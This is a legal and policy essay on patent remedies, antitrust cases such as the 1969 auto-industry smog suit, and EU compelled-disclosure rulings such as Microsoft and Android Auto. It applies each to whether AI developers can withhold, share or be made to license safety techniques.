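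The danger to health did not protect all of Milwaukee's uses of the invention. By 1936 a lower court had forbidden the city to sell Milorganite, a fertiliser the plant made from its sludge, as Judge Evans recounted when the city appealed. People in Milwaukee needed the sewage treatment but not the fertiliser. A judge dealing with an AI safeguard could similarly let a company keep a filter in its existing service but forbid it to sell the filter as a separate product.

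### Refusing an injunction after *eBay*

*Activated Sludge* remained an exception for most of the century. That changed with a dispute over a patent on an electronic market. MercExchange had licensed the patent to other companies but failed to license it to eBay. A jury found that eBay infringed the patent. The trial judge refused an injunction, partly because MercExchange was willing to license and did not itself use the invention. The Federal Circuit reversed, applying a general rule that a patent owner who wins gets an injunction except in unusual cases.

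Justice Thomas (2006), in *eBay Inc. et al. v. MercExchange, L. L. C*, rejected both approaches for a unanimous Supreme Court. A patent owner must pass the ordinary four-factor test for an injunction, which includes irreparable injury and the public interest. Thomas reasoned that a right to exclude does not determine the remedy for violating it. He also warned against assuming that an owner who makes no products can never pass the test, since a university, for example, might reasonably prefer licensing to manufacturing. He wrote that a blanket rule against such owners would be in tension with *Continental Paper Bag*.

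Two groups of justices agreed on this test but expected different results from it. Chief Justice Roberts, with two colleagues, stressed that courts had granted injunctions in the vast majority of patent cases since at least the early 19th century. He thought they had done so because damages let an infringer use an invention against the owner's wishes. Justice Kennedy, with three colleagues, was more concerned about companies that held patents mainly to collect fees. He thought damages might well be enough when the invention was a small part of a larger product and the owner used the threat of an injunction for leverage.

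A court that refuses an injunction still has to deal with future infringement. It can leave the owner to sue again, or it can set a continuing royalty, a payment for each later use. In *Paice v. Toyota*, which concerned a patent on the drivetrain of hybrid cars, the trial judge refused to stop Toyota's sales and ordered it to pay $25 for each car. In 2007 the Federal Circuit accepted that a judge may set such a royalty, but it sent the case back because the trial judge had not explained the figure. In 2009 he raised it to about $98.

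The increase reflects the parties' changed bargaining positions. A jury that sets damages for past use imagines a negotiation before anyone had established that the patent was valid. By the time a judge sets a continuing royalty, the infringer has lost on that point and has to pay more as a result. The *Paice* majority denied that it was creating a compulsory licence, because the order covered only Toyota and not everyone who might want the technology. Judge Rader replied in a separate opinion that calling it something else made no difference. He had a point about Toyota, which could use the invention at a price the owner had not accepted, although other carmakers gained nothing from the order.

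The facts of a later case were closer to those in Milwaukee. A jury found that W. L. Gore had wilfully infringed a patent on artificial blood vessels held by its competitor Bard. In 2009 an Arizona federal judge doubled the damages but let Gore keep selling the grafts because of their importance to patients. She set continuing royalties of 12.5% to 20% of sales, up from the jury's 10% for past use. Even a deliberate infringer that competes directly with the patent owner can avoid an injunction when the product matters enough to people's health.

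*Public Patent Powers* suggests how judges might identify such cases. American statutes already give agencies some control over patents where public health and safety are at stake, where federal money paid for the invention, where government programmes need it, or where the owner has market power. The article argues that courts should consider these recurring reasons when deciding whether to grant injunctions. An AI safeguard could qualify on public safety grounds, but a judge would still want evidence that it reduced harm.

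The federal government has recently pushed to make injunctions easier for patent owners to obtain. In June 2025 the Justice Department and the Patent Office filed a joint statement in *Radian Memory Systems v. Samsung*, a Texas case about computer storage. They argued that even an owner that makes no products may suffer harm that money cannot repair, because the value of a patent can be hard to calculate. In Congress, the RESTORE Patent Rights Act, introduced in February 2025, would create a presumption in favour of an injunction once a court has found infringement. The infringer could rebut the presumption but would have to give reasons for refusing an injunction, whereas *eBay* puts the burden on the owner.

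### The Trade Commission's three refusals

A patent owner can also ask the US International Trade Commission, a federal agency, to keep infringing goods out of the country. The Commission does not award damages and does not apply the *eBay* test. It must, however, consider how an exclusion order would affect public health and welfare, competition, American production and consumers. It has declined to exclude infringing goods on these grounds in three cases:

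| Goods | Year | Why the Commission let them in |
|---|---|---|
| Machines for grinding crankpins, a part of car engines | 1979 | Carmakers needed them to meet fuel-economy rules, and the American supplier could not fill orders fast enough |
| Acceleration tubes for nuclear physics | 1980 | Researchers needed them for basic scientific work |
| Specialised beds for burn patients | 1984 | Hospitals could not get enough of them from the patent owner, and no other treatment was as good |

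The hospital beds are the closest parallel to a withheld safety technique, though their maker was selling them and could not supply enough. An owner that neither uses nor licenses its patent would have trouble reaching the public-interest question, because the Commission protects only patents connected with an American industry in the patented goods. The Commission also cannot exclude digital files sent into the country electronically, because the Federal Circuit ruled in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) that they are not "articles." It could block a shipment of infringing AI chips but not a model that users download from abroad.

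### A rival that uses an idle AI safety patent

Suppose an AI developer holds a patent on a training method that stops models from helping with cyberattacks, but doesn't use it. A rival reads the patent, builds the method into its own model without permission, and finds that it works. The owner sues. If the patent survives the objections American courts often raise to patents on AI methods, the rival owes at least a reasonable royalty for its past use.

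The safeguard in the earlier example is worth $50 million a year to the rival, and a reasonable royalty would be $5 million a year. Three years of use before judgment would bring the rival $150 million in benefits and cost it $15 million in damages. Because the rival knew about the patent, the court might find the infringement wilful and triple the damages to $45 million. If the judge then refused an injunction and raised the royalty about fourfold, as in Toyota's case, the rival would pay about $20 million a year and still be better off with the safeguard. If the judge granted the injunction, the owner could demand up to $50 million a year or refuse to license the safeguard.

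The rival has a better chance of avoiding an injunction because the owner sells nothing that contains the method, which makes the owner's injury harder to prove. But the owner competes with the rival for the same customers and can argue that the rival is using the owner's invention to win them. Judges have more sympathy for that complaint than for one from a company that only collects fees. An injunction could also cause the rival hardship, since it might have to retrain its model, which would be expensive, but a court may give little weight to the cost of undoing deliberate infringement.

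The rival would cite Milwaukee on the public interest and argue that switching off the safeguard would let more attackers use the model. The owner could reasonably reply that Milwaukee could not stop its residents producing sewage, but an AI company can withdraw a model or block the risky requests in some other way. The rival would then need to show that no substitute worked nearly as well and that withdrawing the model would harm the people who depended on it. A judge might also delay the injunction long enough for the rival to replace the method, which would protect users without giving the rival a permanent right to use it.

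A cautious company may not want to take this risk, and its lawyers would probably advise against building a flagship model around a method that a judge could prohibit. The possibility of tripled damages also gives engineers a reason not to read competitors' patents, which defeats much of the purpose of publishing a safety technique. A compelled licence granted beforehand would remove these problems, whereas refusing an injunction afterwards mainly helps companies that were willing to infringe.

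Harsher treatment of idle patents does nothing for a rival that doesn't know the method because its developer has kept it secret. In both *Continental Paper Bag* and *Special Equipment*, the Supreme Court acknowledged that an inventor may keep an invention from the public altogether. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a court can in exceptional circumstances let someone who misappropriated a secret keep using it for a reasonable royalty, but this doesn't help a rival that never had the secret. Harsher treatment of idle patents might even leave the rival worse off, if developers responded by keeping more of their safety techniques secret.

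## The smog case and agreements among AI developers

A company that leaves its own safety patent unused generally breaks no American law. But if it agrees with its rivals that none of them will use the technique, it may violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, the 1890 antitrust statute against agreements that restrain trade. In January 1969 the US Justice Department accused the country's four largest carmakers of making such an agreement about pollution controls. The companies had promised in 1955 to share their patents on this equipment with one another, and the government argued that they had used their cooperation to delay introducing it. They settled within the year, and no court decided whether the accusation was true.

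### The 1955 agreement and the crankcase device

Los Angeles had suffered from smog since the early 1940s. In the 1950s the biochemist Arie Haagen-Smit showed that sunlight turned unburned fuel and nitrogen oxides, mainly from cars, into ozone, which irritates the lungs. Pop History Dig's *Smog Conspiracy* recounts that a Los Angeles County official asked Ford in 1953 what it was doing about exhaust gases. Ford replied that the gases dispersed quickly and that it had done no research on eliminating them.

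That year the carmakers agreed to study the problem together. On 1 July 1955 they signed a cross-licence, an agreement in which each company lets the others use its patents. They also promised to share all their technical data on the licensed devices through a committee of their trade association. According to Judge Real (1973), in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the arrangement also stopped each company from publishing its results or offering a finished device to the public without the others' consent. He considered the cross-licence itself lawful but found the consent requirement more troubling, because it let the slowest company hold back the rest.

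The government's main example was a simple device called positive crankcase ventilation. When an engine runs, some gas leaks past the pistons into the crankcase, the housing around the crankshaft. Older engines released this gas into the air through a pipe. The device uses the engine's suction to draw the gas back into the cylinders, where at least part of it burns. Experts at the time thought about a quarter of a car's pollution came from the crankcase. When the government sued, TIME reported that the device added $5 to $10 to the price of a car.

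An engineer at Sun Oil had written papers about the idea in the early 1920s, and a former federal emissions official remembered a Studebaker conversion kit from about 1936 that was little more than a length of copper tubing. General Motors patented a valve for the purpose in 1959, and the industry used it without paying royalties, so every carmaker had the method and permission to use it.

General Motors fitted the device to its 1961 models for California, and the industry fitted it to cars nationwide from the 1963 models. Fifteen states later set out the alleged agreement behind this timing in the State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970). They alleged that in 1961 the companies agreed to wait until 1963 outside California, although they could have fitted the device to 1962 models and some of them were willing to do so. The states and the Justice Department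 between them described three delays:

| Equipment | Alleged conduct | Introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Crankcase ventilation | A 1961 agreement to wait an extra year outside California | California, 1961 models; elsewhere, 1963 models |
| Improved crankcase ventilation | An agreement in 1962 and 1963 to delay an improvement that California planned to require | California, January 1964; elsewhere, 1968 models |
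| Exhaust controls | False claims that it was technologically impossible to fit them to 1966 models | California, 1966 models |

American factories made about 8.6 million passenger cars in 1966, and California accounted for roughly 10% of the national market. At that rate, delaying the crankcase device by a year outside California would leave about 7.7 million cars without it and save buyers between $39 million and $77 million in total. Production was lower in 1962, but the device would still have cost only about $5 to $10 per car.

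### Outside inventors and California's trigger

The alleged agreement also covered inventions from outside the industry. The carmakers would appraise an outsider's patent jointly, and if one of them obtained a licence, the others had to receive equally good terms. This would weaken an inventor's bargaining position. A carmaker that expected to earn an extra $10 million from being the first to sell a cleaner car might pay an inventor several million dollars for early use of a device. It would have no reason to pay for a head start if its rivals could get the device at the same time on the same terms.

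California used a state law to overcome the carmakers' reluctance. The law required new cars sold in the state to have a certified exhaust device starting one year after officials had certified two. Chemical companies and muffler makers began to develop catalytic devices for this market, and in June 1964 the state approved four, none of them made by a carmaker. On 12 August the carmakers agreed to meet the deadline for 1966 models.

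The carmakers did so without buying any of the four devices. They adjusted their engines to burn fuel more completely, an approach Chrysler had known about since 1957. The outside inventors had forced the industry to act but lost the sales they had hoped for. One inventor, William Sturtz, later asked the court in the government's case to make the carmakers buy his device, but the judge did not let him join. California's law, like the EU's duty to mark AI-generated text, required a result and let companies choose the technique.

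California's experience also complicates the government's theory, because the carmakers might have waited for a legal requirement even without an agreement. Everyone shares the benefit of cleaner air, as with protection against an AI catastrophe, so a company that moved first might have gained few customers. Some carmakers apparently saw an advantage in moving early, though. Pop History Dig recounts that Ford boasted to the press about an experimental exhaust device in 1957, and that the other carmakers rebuked it for breaking their united front.

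### A settlement without findings

A grand jury investigated the carmakers for 18 months but issued no indictment. The Justice Department had not asked for one. The foreman, Martin Walshbren, thought the jurors would have brought charges if prosecutors had requested them, and he was angry about the eventual settlement. He told the Los Angeles Times that there was much more to the case, but that he could not say much without risking jail (Mother Jones, 2000).

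The department filed a civil suit on 10 January 1969 against General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It asked the court to bar future collusion but sought no fine or damages. The companies denied wrongdoing, and Chrysler warned that the charges would discourage the joint work on pollution that the government wanted. Lloyd Cutler, the trade association's lawyer, told the court he knew of no earlier case against an industry for sharing technology to solve a public health problem.

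In September the two sides announced a consent decree, a settlement that a judge turns into a binding order. Cities, states and members of Congress objected and wanted a trial, partly because a judgment against the carmakers would have helped other victims sue for triple damages. Under the Clayton Act, another antitrust statute, such a judgment can serve as initial proof of a violation in later private cases, but a consent decree entered before any testimony cannot.

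Judge Jesse Curtis approved the settlement in October 1969, and the Supreme Court affirmed it the following March. In *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n*, Curtis (1970) explained that the decree gave the government nearly everything it could have won at trial, years sooner. The government might also have lost at trial, because its case rested on what he called a "novel and unadjudicated theory". Antitrust cases usually concerned prices or the division of markets, but this one concerned an alleged agreement to limit competition to introduce a safer product, a practice the consumer advocate Ralph Nader called "product fixing".

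More of the government's evidence came out in 1971, when Congressman Phil Burton put a 1968 Justice Department memo into the Congressional Record. In it, government lawyers described the companies' efforts to delay pollution controls and took the evidence seriously enough to recommend a criminal case. But the memo is the prosecution's account, and the carmakers never had to answer it at trial.

Dozens of states and cities brought their own suits to make the carmakers pay for fitting pollution controls to cars already on the road. In 1973 an appeals court ruled that the states and cities could not claim damages under antitrust law but left open whether a judge could order other remedies. Judge Real then dismissed 34 of the suits. He assumed, for his ruling, that the companies had agreed to delay installing devices that were ready. He held that antitrust law could restore competition between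 the carmakers but could not make them clean up the air, and that pollution was a matter for nuisance law, which deals with harm to the public.

His reasoning matters for any safety technique that rivals agree to withhold. A successful antitrust case can end the agreement, but it may do nothing for people already harmed by the delay or for products already in use. By then the states' lawyers had also told Real that the carmakers were "now competing like crazy", conceding that the collusion was over.

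### The decree's terms on patents and reports

The original decree prohibited the carmakers from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from taking joint positions before regulators, according to a summary in the Environmental Law Reporter. In August 1981 the Justice Department and the companies agreed not to renew these restrictions. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that they had ignored a statute requiring the government to explain such a change and invite public comment. Curtis (1981), in *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc*, let the group join the case and set aside the agreement until the parties followed the procedure.

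The *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California replaced the terms of the 1969 decree. It still prohibited the carmakers from agreeing to delay installing a device or to restrict one another's decisions about when to install it. They could conduct joint research, and they could submit joint statements to regulators as long as they did not agree to withhold individual ones.

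The judgment also required the carmakers to grant a royalty-free licence to anyone who asked in writing. The licence allowed the holder to make, use or sell pollution-control devices under American patents that the carmakers had obtained or applied for before 29 October 1969 and had shared under the 1955 agreement. If a carmaker owed someone else royalties on the licensee's sales, it could pass that cost on to the licensee. Licensees could still challenge the patents in court, and a carmaker could not use an equivalent foreign patent to stop them from exporting what they made in the United States.

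The trade association also had to give the Environmental Protection Agency copies of the technical reports that the carmakers had prepared or exchanged in the two years before the 1969 decree. The list of these reports runs to 26 pages and includes General Motors' work on a charcoal canister that trapped fuel vapour, Toyota's report on a catalytic converter and Ford's 35-page study of ways to control nitrogen oxides. Some of the reports were due by 31 October 1969, so at least part of the list evidently dates from the original decree.

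These reports would have given an outside engineer more than the patents alone, including test results and measurement methods. But they went to a government agency, which the judgment did not require to share them with licensees. The carmakers also did not have to lend engineers or help anyone build a working device. By 1982, the newest report was 13 years old.

The licence did not cover later inventions, which preserved the carmakers' incentive to invent. Suppose a company can develop a device for $20 million and expects to earn $30 million from being the only one to have it. If it has promised to share every future invention free of charge, it can expect to lose most of the $30 million but will still have to spend the $20 million. A licence on an existing device comes after the company has spent the money, so it does not affect that decision, although companies that expect more such orders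 may invest less.

For the same reason, the 1982 judgment required carmakers to send the Justice Department a copy of any agreement they signed to share future patents. The same duty applied to agreements to limit publicity about research, to appraise outsiders' patents jointly or to demand equal terms from outside inventors. The judgment did not ban any of these practices outright, and it expired after five years.

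The compelled licence could help outside manufacturers, but it did not address the government's main accusation, that the four carmakers had agreed to wait for one another before installing devices. They already had rights to one another's patents at the time of the alleged agreement. The ban on such agreements mattered more, because it left each company free to install a device before its rivals were ready.

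### Antitrust law on safety agreements

American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever the reasons for them. They assess most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any benefits to it. Since 1984 a federal statute has guaranteed this more lenient treatment to joint research ventures. If the partners notify the government, anyone who later wins a case against the venture can generally recover only actual damages, rather than triple damages.

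A safety purpose does not excuse every restriction on competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their rule against competitive bidding by arguing that bidding would push prices down, encourage shoddy work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider this defence, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and an industry could not reverse that decision by itself. Companies that think competition is dangerous have to ask the government for a rule, and American law generally protects their right to make such requests jointly.

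In 2021 the European Commission decided a stronger case on facts similar to those of the smog case. It found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had colluded over equipment that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. The companies could clean exhaust better than the law required, but avoided competing to do so by agreeing on the size of the fluid tanks and how far a car should travel between refills. The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the cartel. The case is stronger because all three companies admitted taking part, so the accusations are not untested.

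The Commission accepted some of what the engineers had discussed, such as a standard filler neck for the AdBlue tank. The standard neck made the technology easier to use and did not limit how well any company could clean its exhaust.

AI developers could make agreements of both kinds. Suppose three of them share a filter that blocks requests for help with cyberattacks. If each can install it as soon as it wants, customers get safer models sooner, and the agreement should be fairly easy to defend. If the companies promise that none will install the filter until all three are ready, they are doing what the government accused the carmakers of.

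A promise not to release any new model without the filter is harder to judge. It would speed up the use of a safety technique but also restrict what the companies sell. The companies could argue that the promise sets a quality standard, which courts often accept. But after *Professional Engineers*, they would have trouble defending it by arguing that competition between AI developers is itself too dangerous. The smog case offers little guidance because the carmakers were accused of delaying the safety equipment, not the cars.

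### OpenAI's patent pledge and shared licences

A patent owner can also give up some of its power to exclude rivals without an agreement with them. OpenAI pledged in *Our approach to patents* (2025) to "only use our patents defensively". If OpenAI patented a safeguard, a rival could read the patent and use the method with some confidence that OpenAI would not sue. The pledge raises little antitrust concern because OpenAI made it alone and it does not require any developer to wait for another.

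The pledge protects a party only as long as that party does not threaten or bring a claim against OpenAI, help someone else to do so, or "engage in activities that harm us or our users". The first condition is not limited to patent claims. On this wording, Elon Musk's company xAI lost the pledge's protection when it sued OpenAI in 2025 over alleged theft of trade secrets. The last condition does not specify what counts as harm or who decides, so it could exclude a competitor simply for taking business from OpenAI.

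OpenAI also did not promise to keep the pledge permanently or to bind anyone who later buys its patents. A rival that had relied on the pledge could argue in court that it would be unfair to let OpenAI break it, but by then the rival would already have built the method into its models, so a signed licence would be safer. The pledge does not mention know-how either, and it gives nobody access to a method that OpenAI keeps secret.

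A patent pool can give its members firmer rights, because they sign licences with one another. The Shared AI License Foundation, which dates from April 2026, is an attempt to share licences in AI. Whether such a pool covers a particular safety technique depends on which patents it requires members to contribute. A pool limited to basic model technology might leave out a separate filter or monitoring tool, and no pool can license the patents of a developer that stays outside it. If members can withdraw their patents when they leave, the others may lose the right to a method they already use.

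The 1955 cross-licence raises two further questions about any AI patent pool. One is whether members must share future inventions, which can weaken their incentive to invent. The other is whether a member needs the others' consent before it publishes or uses a technique. A pool that doesn't require consent is much less likely to delay the introduction of a safeguard.

### The Frontier Model Forum and the proposed exemption

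The largest American developers already exchange some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in AI systems, threats against them and capabilities that could cause serious harm.

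Such information can help a competitor protect its own models. If one company discovers a phrase that makes models ignore their safety training, it can warn the others before attackers spread it. But a member could report the phrase and keep secret the training data it used to make its own model resist that phrase.

In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind held talks on safety, which raised the question of whether closer cooperation would break antitrust law. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, has objected. OpenAI says it does not need a waiver.

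OpenAI's position is reasonable for much of what the companies might want to do, since existing law probably allows them to exchange warnings, conduct joint safety research and license safeguards to one another, provided they don't discuss prices or product plans. The position is less convincing for an agreement on when to release models or how quickly to develop them. An exemption could also help with lawful cooperation that cautious lawyers would otherwise discourage, because a company that misjudges the law risks triple damages.

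An exemption for any agreement made to improve safety might have protected the carmakers, whose stated purpose in 1955 was to reduce pollution. Congress could instead exempt exchanges of safety information and licences to use safeguards, but not agreements that stop a company from publishing or adopting a safeguard before its rivals. If Congress also wanted to let developers agree to delay dangerous models, it could require a public agency to approve each agreement and set an end date.

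An exemption would permit developers to share their safety techniques but would not require it. A developer that wanted to keep a safeguard to itself could stay out of the talks, and section 1 of the Sherman Act would not apply because it requires an agreement. A rival would then have to rely on the laws that govern a single company's refusal to deal.

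## Microsoft in Europe and the compelled release of secret technical information

European Union competition law can require a dominant company to supply its rivals, even when the company decided alone to refuse them. A company is dominant if it has enough market power to act largely without regard to competitors and customers. In March 2004 the European Commission, which enforces this law, ordered Microsoft to tell makers of competing server software how Windows computers communicate with one another. Microsoft lost its main court challenge in September 2007, and the Commission did not accept its terms for releasing the information until a month later.

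### The information Microsoft withheld

The dispute concerned work group servers, the computers that store shared files, run the printers and check passwords in an office network. These servers exchange messages with employees' PCs and with one another under sets of rules called protocols. If someone changes a password on one server, for example, a protocol governs how that server sends the change to the others. A competing server that did not follow Microsoft's protocols could still do some of this work, but employees might have to log on twice.

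In September 1998 Sun Microsystems, which made a rival server system called Solaris, asked Microsoft for the information it needed to make Solaris work fully with Windows. According to the Court of First Instance (2007), Microsoft replied that it had already published what Sun wanted and suggested that Sun send staff to its developer conference. Sun complained to the Commission that December.

Microsoft had shared more technical information when it was new to the server market. In 1994 it licensed some Windows source code to AT&T, and Sun used AT&T's work to build a product that let a Solaris server manage a Windows network. Microsoft and AT&T later decided not to extend the licence to newer systems. Novell, then the market leader, had reverse-engineered some of the protocols, but its product did not work with Windows 2000. A rival that lawfully uncovers a secret may therefore lose the benefit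 as soon as the owner changes its product.

The Commission wanted Microsoft to release specifications, not source code. A specification describes the messages and responses a server must send. The source code shows how Microsoft's programmers made Windows do this. Sun's engineers would still have to write their own software, which would be slow and expensive, but they would know what it had to do.

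The order gave Microsoft 120 days to make complete and accurate specifications available to any company that wanted to develop work group server software. Microsoft had to allow their use on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms and let companies examine the information before buying a licence. The European Commission explained when it announced the remedies that Microsoft also had to update the specifications whenever it released new versions of its products. The Commission fined Microsoft €497.2 million, which also covered the separate offence of bundling its media player with Windows.

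### The four parts of the refusal test

Microsoft appealed to the Court of First Instance, now the General Court, arguing that its protocols were valuable trade secrets, some of them covered by patents and copyright. The Commission replied that secrets deserved less protection, because a company creates a secret simply by deciding not to tell anyone. Without settling this question, the judges treated the secrets as equivalent to intellectual property and applied the test most favourable to Microsoft.

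Under that test, even a dominant company may refuse to license its intellectual property except in exceptional circumstances. Such circumstances existed in the *Magill* case of 1995, in which Irish and British broadcasters had used copyright in their programme listings to stop a publisher from producing a weekly guide to every channel. In Microsoft's case the court examined whether the information was indispensable, whether the refusal was likely to eliminate effective competition, whether it blocked a new product that consumers wanted, and whether Microsoft had an objective justification.

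Information is indispensable if a competitor cannot stay in business on a neighbouring market without it. Here the neighbouring market was server software, and Microsoft's power came from its share of more than 90% of PC operating systems. Microsoft listed five other ways to make rival servers work with Windows, such as using public internet protocols or adding software to every PC. The court accepted the Commission's view that these did not work well enough for a rival to compete seriously. Surveys that Microsoft itself had submitted supported the Commission. In one, managers of computer systems scored four types of server software, with 5 as the highest mark:

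| Feature | Windows | NetWare (Novell) | Linux | UNIX (including Sun) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability and availability | 3.63 | 4.01 | 4.10 | 4.55 |
| Built-in security | 3.14 | 3.82 | 3.73 | 4.09 |
| Working with Windows PCs | 4.87 | 3.78 | 3.43 | 3.29 |

Windows had the lowest scores for reliability and security but scored well above its competitors for working with Windows PCs. The judges concluded that this advantage explained much of Microsoft's success.

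The Commission had to show only that the refusal was likely to eliminate effective competition, even if a few rivals survived in small niches. Microsoft's share of operating systems for servers costing under $25,000 had risen from 25.4% in 1996 to 64.9% in 2002. The court thought the Commission was right to act early, because customers who had built a network around Windows would be hard to win back.

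Microsoft objected that nobody had identified a new product that its refusal was blocking, since its rivals already sold server software. The court answered that a refusal can also harm consumers by limiting technical development. With the specifications, rivals could offer servers that were more secure or reliable than Microsoft's and also worked properly with Windows. WilmerHale's *Nothing New under the Sun?* argues that the judgment depended on its facts and made little new law. The claim that it made little new law is harder to accept here, because it is easier to prove that a refusal limits technical development than that it blocks a particular product, such as the television guide in *Magill*.

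The judges also deferred to the Commission on complex economic questions. They looked only for a manifest error, so they did not decide for themselves how well a rival server had to work with Windows.

### Microsoft's argument about its incentive to innovate

Once the other three parts are met, the dominant company can still defend its refusal with an objective justification, but it must produce the evidence. Microsoft relied on its intellectual property and said that forced disclosure would remove its incentive to create more. The court replied, in the judgment republished at Fortune as *Full text* (Fortt, 2007), that owning intellectual property could not by itself justify a refusal, because then no refusal to license would ever be unlawful. The judges also saw no reason to protect a secret more strongly than an invention described publicly in a patent application.

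They found Microsoft's claims about its incentives vague and theoretical, since the company had not said which technologies it would stop developing. Software firms often disclosed this kind of information voluntarily, because a product is worth more when other products work with it. Microsoft had also been licensing some of its protocols in the United States since 2002 under an antitrust settlement, and it told the Commission that it had noticed no harm to its incentives.

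The court found only that Microsoft had failed to prove that this disclosure would harm innovation, not that forced disclosure is generally harmless to it. The disclosure left Microsoft's source code secret and would not let rivals copy Windows. Microsoft's argument about duration was stronger. Its American obligations lasted five years, whereas the European order had no end date and covered future versions of Windows. A company gains less from improving its product if it must share each improvement as it makes it.

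### Unusable documents and disputed royalties

Microsoft asked the court to suspend the order during its appeal, but the court's president refused in December 2004. Microsoft eventually produced thousands of pages of documentation. In October 2005 the Commission appointed Neil Barrett, a British computer scientist whom Microsoft had put forward, as the trustee to monitor compliance. He reported that programmers could not use the documents to build a working product. Microsoft complained that the Commission had never made clear what it wanted, and in January 2006 Microsoft offered to license some of its source code instead. The Commission did not accept this as a substitute, because a programmer would still have to work out the rules from the code.

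In July 2006 the Commission fined Microsoft €280.5 million for failing to provide complete and accurate documentation. The fine was €1.5 million for each of the 187 days from 16 December 2005 to 20 June 2006.

In 2007 the court annulled the part of the order that created Barrett's role as trustee, because the Commission had given an outsider investigative powers that only it could exercise. The trustee could act on his own initiative and had access to Microsoft's offices, staff and source code, with no time limit and at Microsoft's expense. The Commission could still hire its own technical experts, but it is hard for an outsider to check whether a specification is complete without access to the source code.

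The parties also disagreed about the price. A licence to Microsoft's secret information did not include its patents, which it licensed separately:

| Date of offer | Secret information | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Initial offer | 2.98% of the licensee's product revenue | 3.87% |
| May 2007, for sales in Europe | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 22 October 2007 | €10,000, paid once | 0.4%, optional |

A competitor with annual sales of €100 million would have paid almost €3 million a year for the information under the initial offer, but €10,000 in total under the final terms.

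The difference came from how the Commission valued the information. Any rival would pay a great deal to make its servers work with Windows, but much of the value of doing so came from Microsoft's hold on the PC market. The Commission would let Microsoft charge only for innovation in the protocols themselves. In March 2007 it took the preliminary view that they contained no significant innovation, rejecting 1,500 pages of submissions from Microsoft (BBC).

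On 27 February 2008 the Commission fined Microsoft another €899 million for charging unreasonable prices for the information before 22 October 2007 (EUbusiness, 2008). The General Court upheld that decision in June 2012 but reduced the fine to €860 million because the Commission had allowed Microsoft to limit the distribution of open-source products based on the information until the 2007 judgment. The three fines totalled about €1.64 billion.

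The documentation did help at least one competitor. Samba, an open-source project that lets other systems act as servers for Windows PCs, obtained access in December 2007 through a foundation that paid the €10,000. In December 2012, more than eight years after the Commission's order, Samba released a version that could act as the central server in a modern Windows network.

### Android Auto and platforms open to others

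In February 2025 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, made it easier to challenge some refusals. The case concerned Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. In 2018 the energy company Enel X launched JuicePass, an app that helps drivers find and reserve charging stations, and asked Google to make it work with Android Auto. Google refused, and Italy's competition authority fined it more than €102 million, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that a dominant undertaking’s refusal to ensure that its platform* (2025).

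Clifford Chance's *The Android Auto Judgment of the EU Court of Justice* (2025) points out that Enel's app continued to succeed without Android Auto. Access would have made the app more convenient but was not indispensable. The Court of Justice held that access need not be indispensable when a dominant company has built a platform for other companies to use as well as itself. An authority must still show that the refusal could harm competition. The company may have to develop the missing technical link in return for appropriate payment. It can refuse if no suitable template exists for that kind of app and access would compromise the platform's security or integrity (Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025)).

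Indispensability still matters for assets that a company developed only for its own use, which probably include most secret safety techniques. But Vandenborre, Frese and colleagues (2025), in *CJEU Ruling Supports Third-Party Access to Dominant Digital Platforms*, conclude that a company that has opened an asset to others is likely to break the law if it later hinders access for particular firms. If a dominant AI developer let outside companies run their models' answers through its safety filter and then cut one of them off, the excluded company might regain the use of the filter, but it would not learn how the filter works. The rule also gives a cautious developer a reason not to open its filter to outsiders.

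### The American approach

American antitrust law imposes a much weaker duty to deal with rivals. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a telephone company had a statutory duty to let competitors use its local network, and a customer of one competitor complained that the company had deliberately filled competitors' orders badly. The Supreme Court held that the alleged conduct did not violate antitrust law. Justice Scalia gave three reasons for caution about forced sharing: it can reduce the incentive to invest, it requires judges to set prices and terms, and it may help competitors collude. The long dispute over Microsoft's royalties is good evidence for the second reason.

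The Court left a narrow exception, based on a 1985 case in which a ski company stopped selling a joint ticket with its smaller rival. The company had offered the ticket voluntarily for years and appeared to give up short-term profits to hurt the rival. A developer that abruptly stopped licensing a profitable safeguard might qualify, but one that had never shared its technique almost certainly would not.

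Patents give a company further protection. Xerox refused to sell patented parts to independent companies that repaired its copiers, or to license them its copyrighted manuals and software. The Federal Circuit ruled for Xerox in *In re Independent Service Organizations Antitrust Litigation* (2000), holding that a patent owner may refuse to sell or license its invention whatever its motive, unless it obtained the patent by fraud, brings a sham lawsuit or uses the patent to force customers to buy something else. Another appeals court took a stricter view in 1997, when it let a jury decide that Kodak's reliance on its patents was a pretext. But under the Xerox decision, a developer could withhold a patented AI safeguard purely to make rivals' models look dangerous.

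An American court can still order disclosure to remedy a different violation. The U.S. government sued Microsoft over its treatment of the Netscape browser and Sun's Java technology, and the settlement required Microsoft to license the protocols that connect Windows PCs to servers. The European order also covered the protocols that connect servers to each other.

### The test applied to a secret AI safeguard

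Suppose an AI developer has a secret training method that makes its models much less likely to help with cyberattacks, and a competitor asks the Commission to make the developer share it. The competitor would first have to show that the developer was dominant. Microsoft had more than 90% of its market, while several AI companies now sell models of broadly similar ability. If none of them is dominant, the request fails before anyone considers the four parts of the test.

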